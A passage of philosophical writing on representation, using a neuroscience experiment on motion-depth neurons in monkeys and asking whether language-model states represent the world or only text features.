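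The causal condition narrows down what a state represents. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but the traveller's behaviour doesn't depend on that information, so the map doesn't represent it. Similarly, a feature that correlates with both truth and familiarity would not represent truth if the network used it only for its information about familiarity.

Experiments can make this kind of distinction in a brain. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* describes a display in which two transparent sheets of dots move in opposite directions and look like a rotating cylinder. The direction of rotation depends on which sheet is nearer. Strengthening a signal for rightward motion at every depth, or for nearness regardless of motion, should not favour either rotation, but strengthening a signal for the combination "rightward and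 near" should favour one. The study found that neurons coding such combinations play a causal role in what the monkeys report, which counts against describing the signal as motion alone or depth alone.

The neurons might still encode either "rightward and near" or the rotation itself, because both predict the same reports about the cylinder. Stimulating the neurons while the animal judges a flat sheet of dots might show which one they encode.

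Yetman's conditions leave a similar gap, because one state can meet all four for two variables that always vary together. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. A state that affects what a model writes about rain might track rain or just the ways people write about it. Causal tests could support one description over the other in cases where the text doesn't match the weather, as in fiction or false weather reports, but showing that the model uses the state would not be enough to decide between them.
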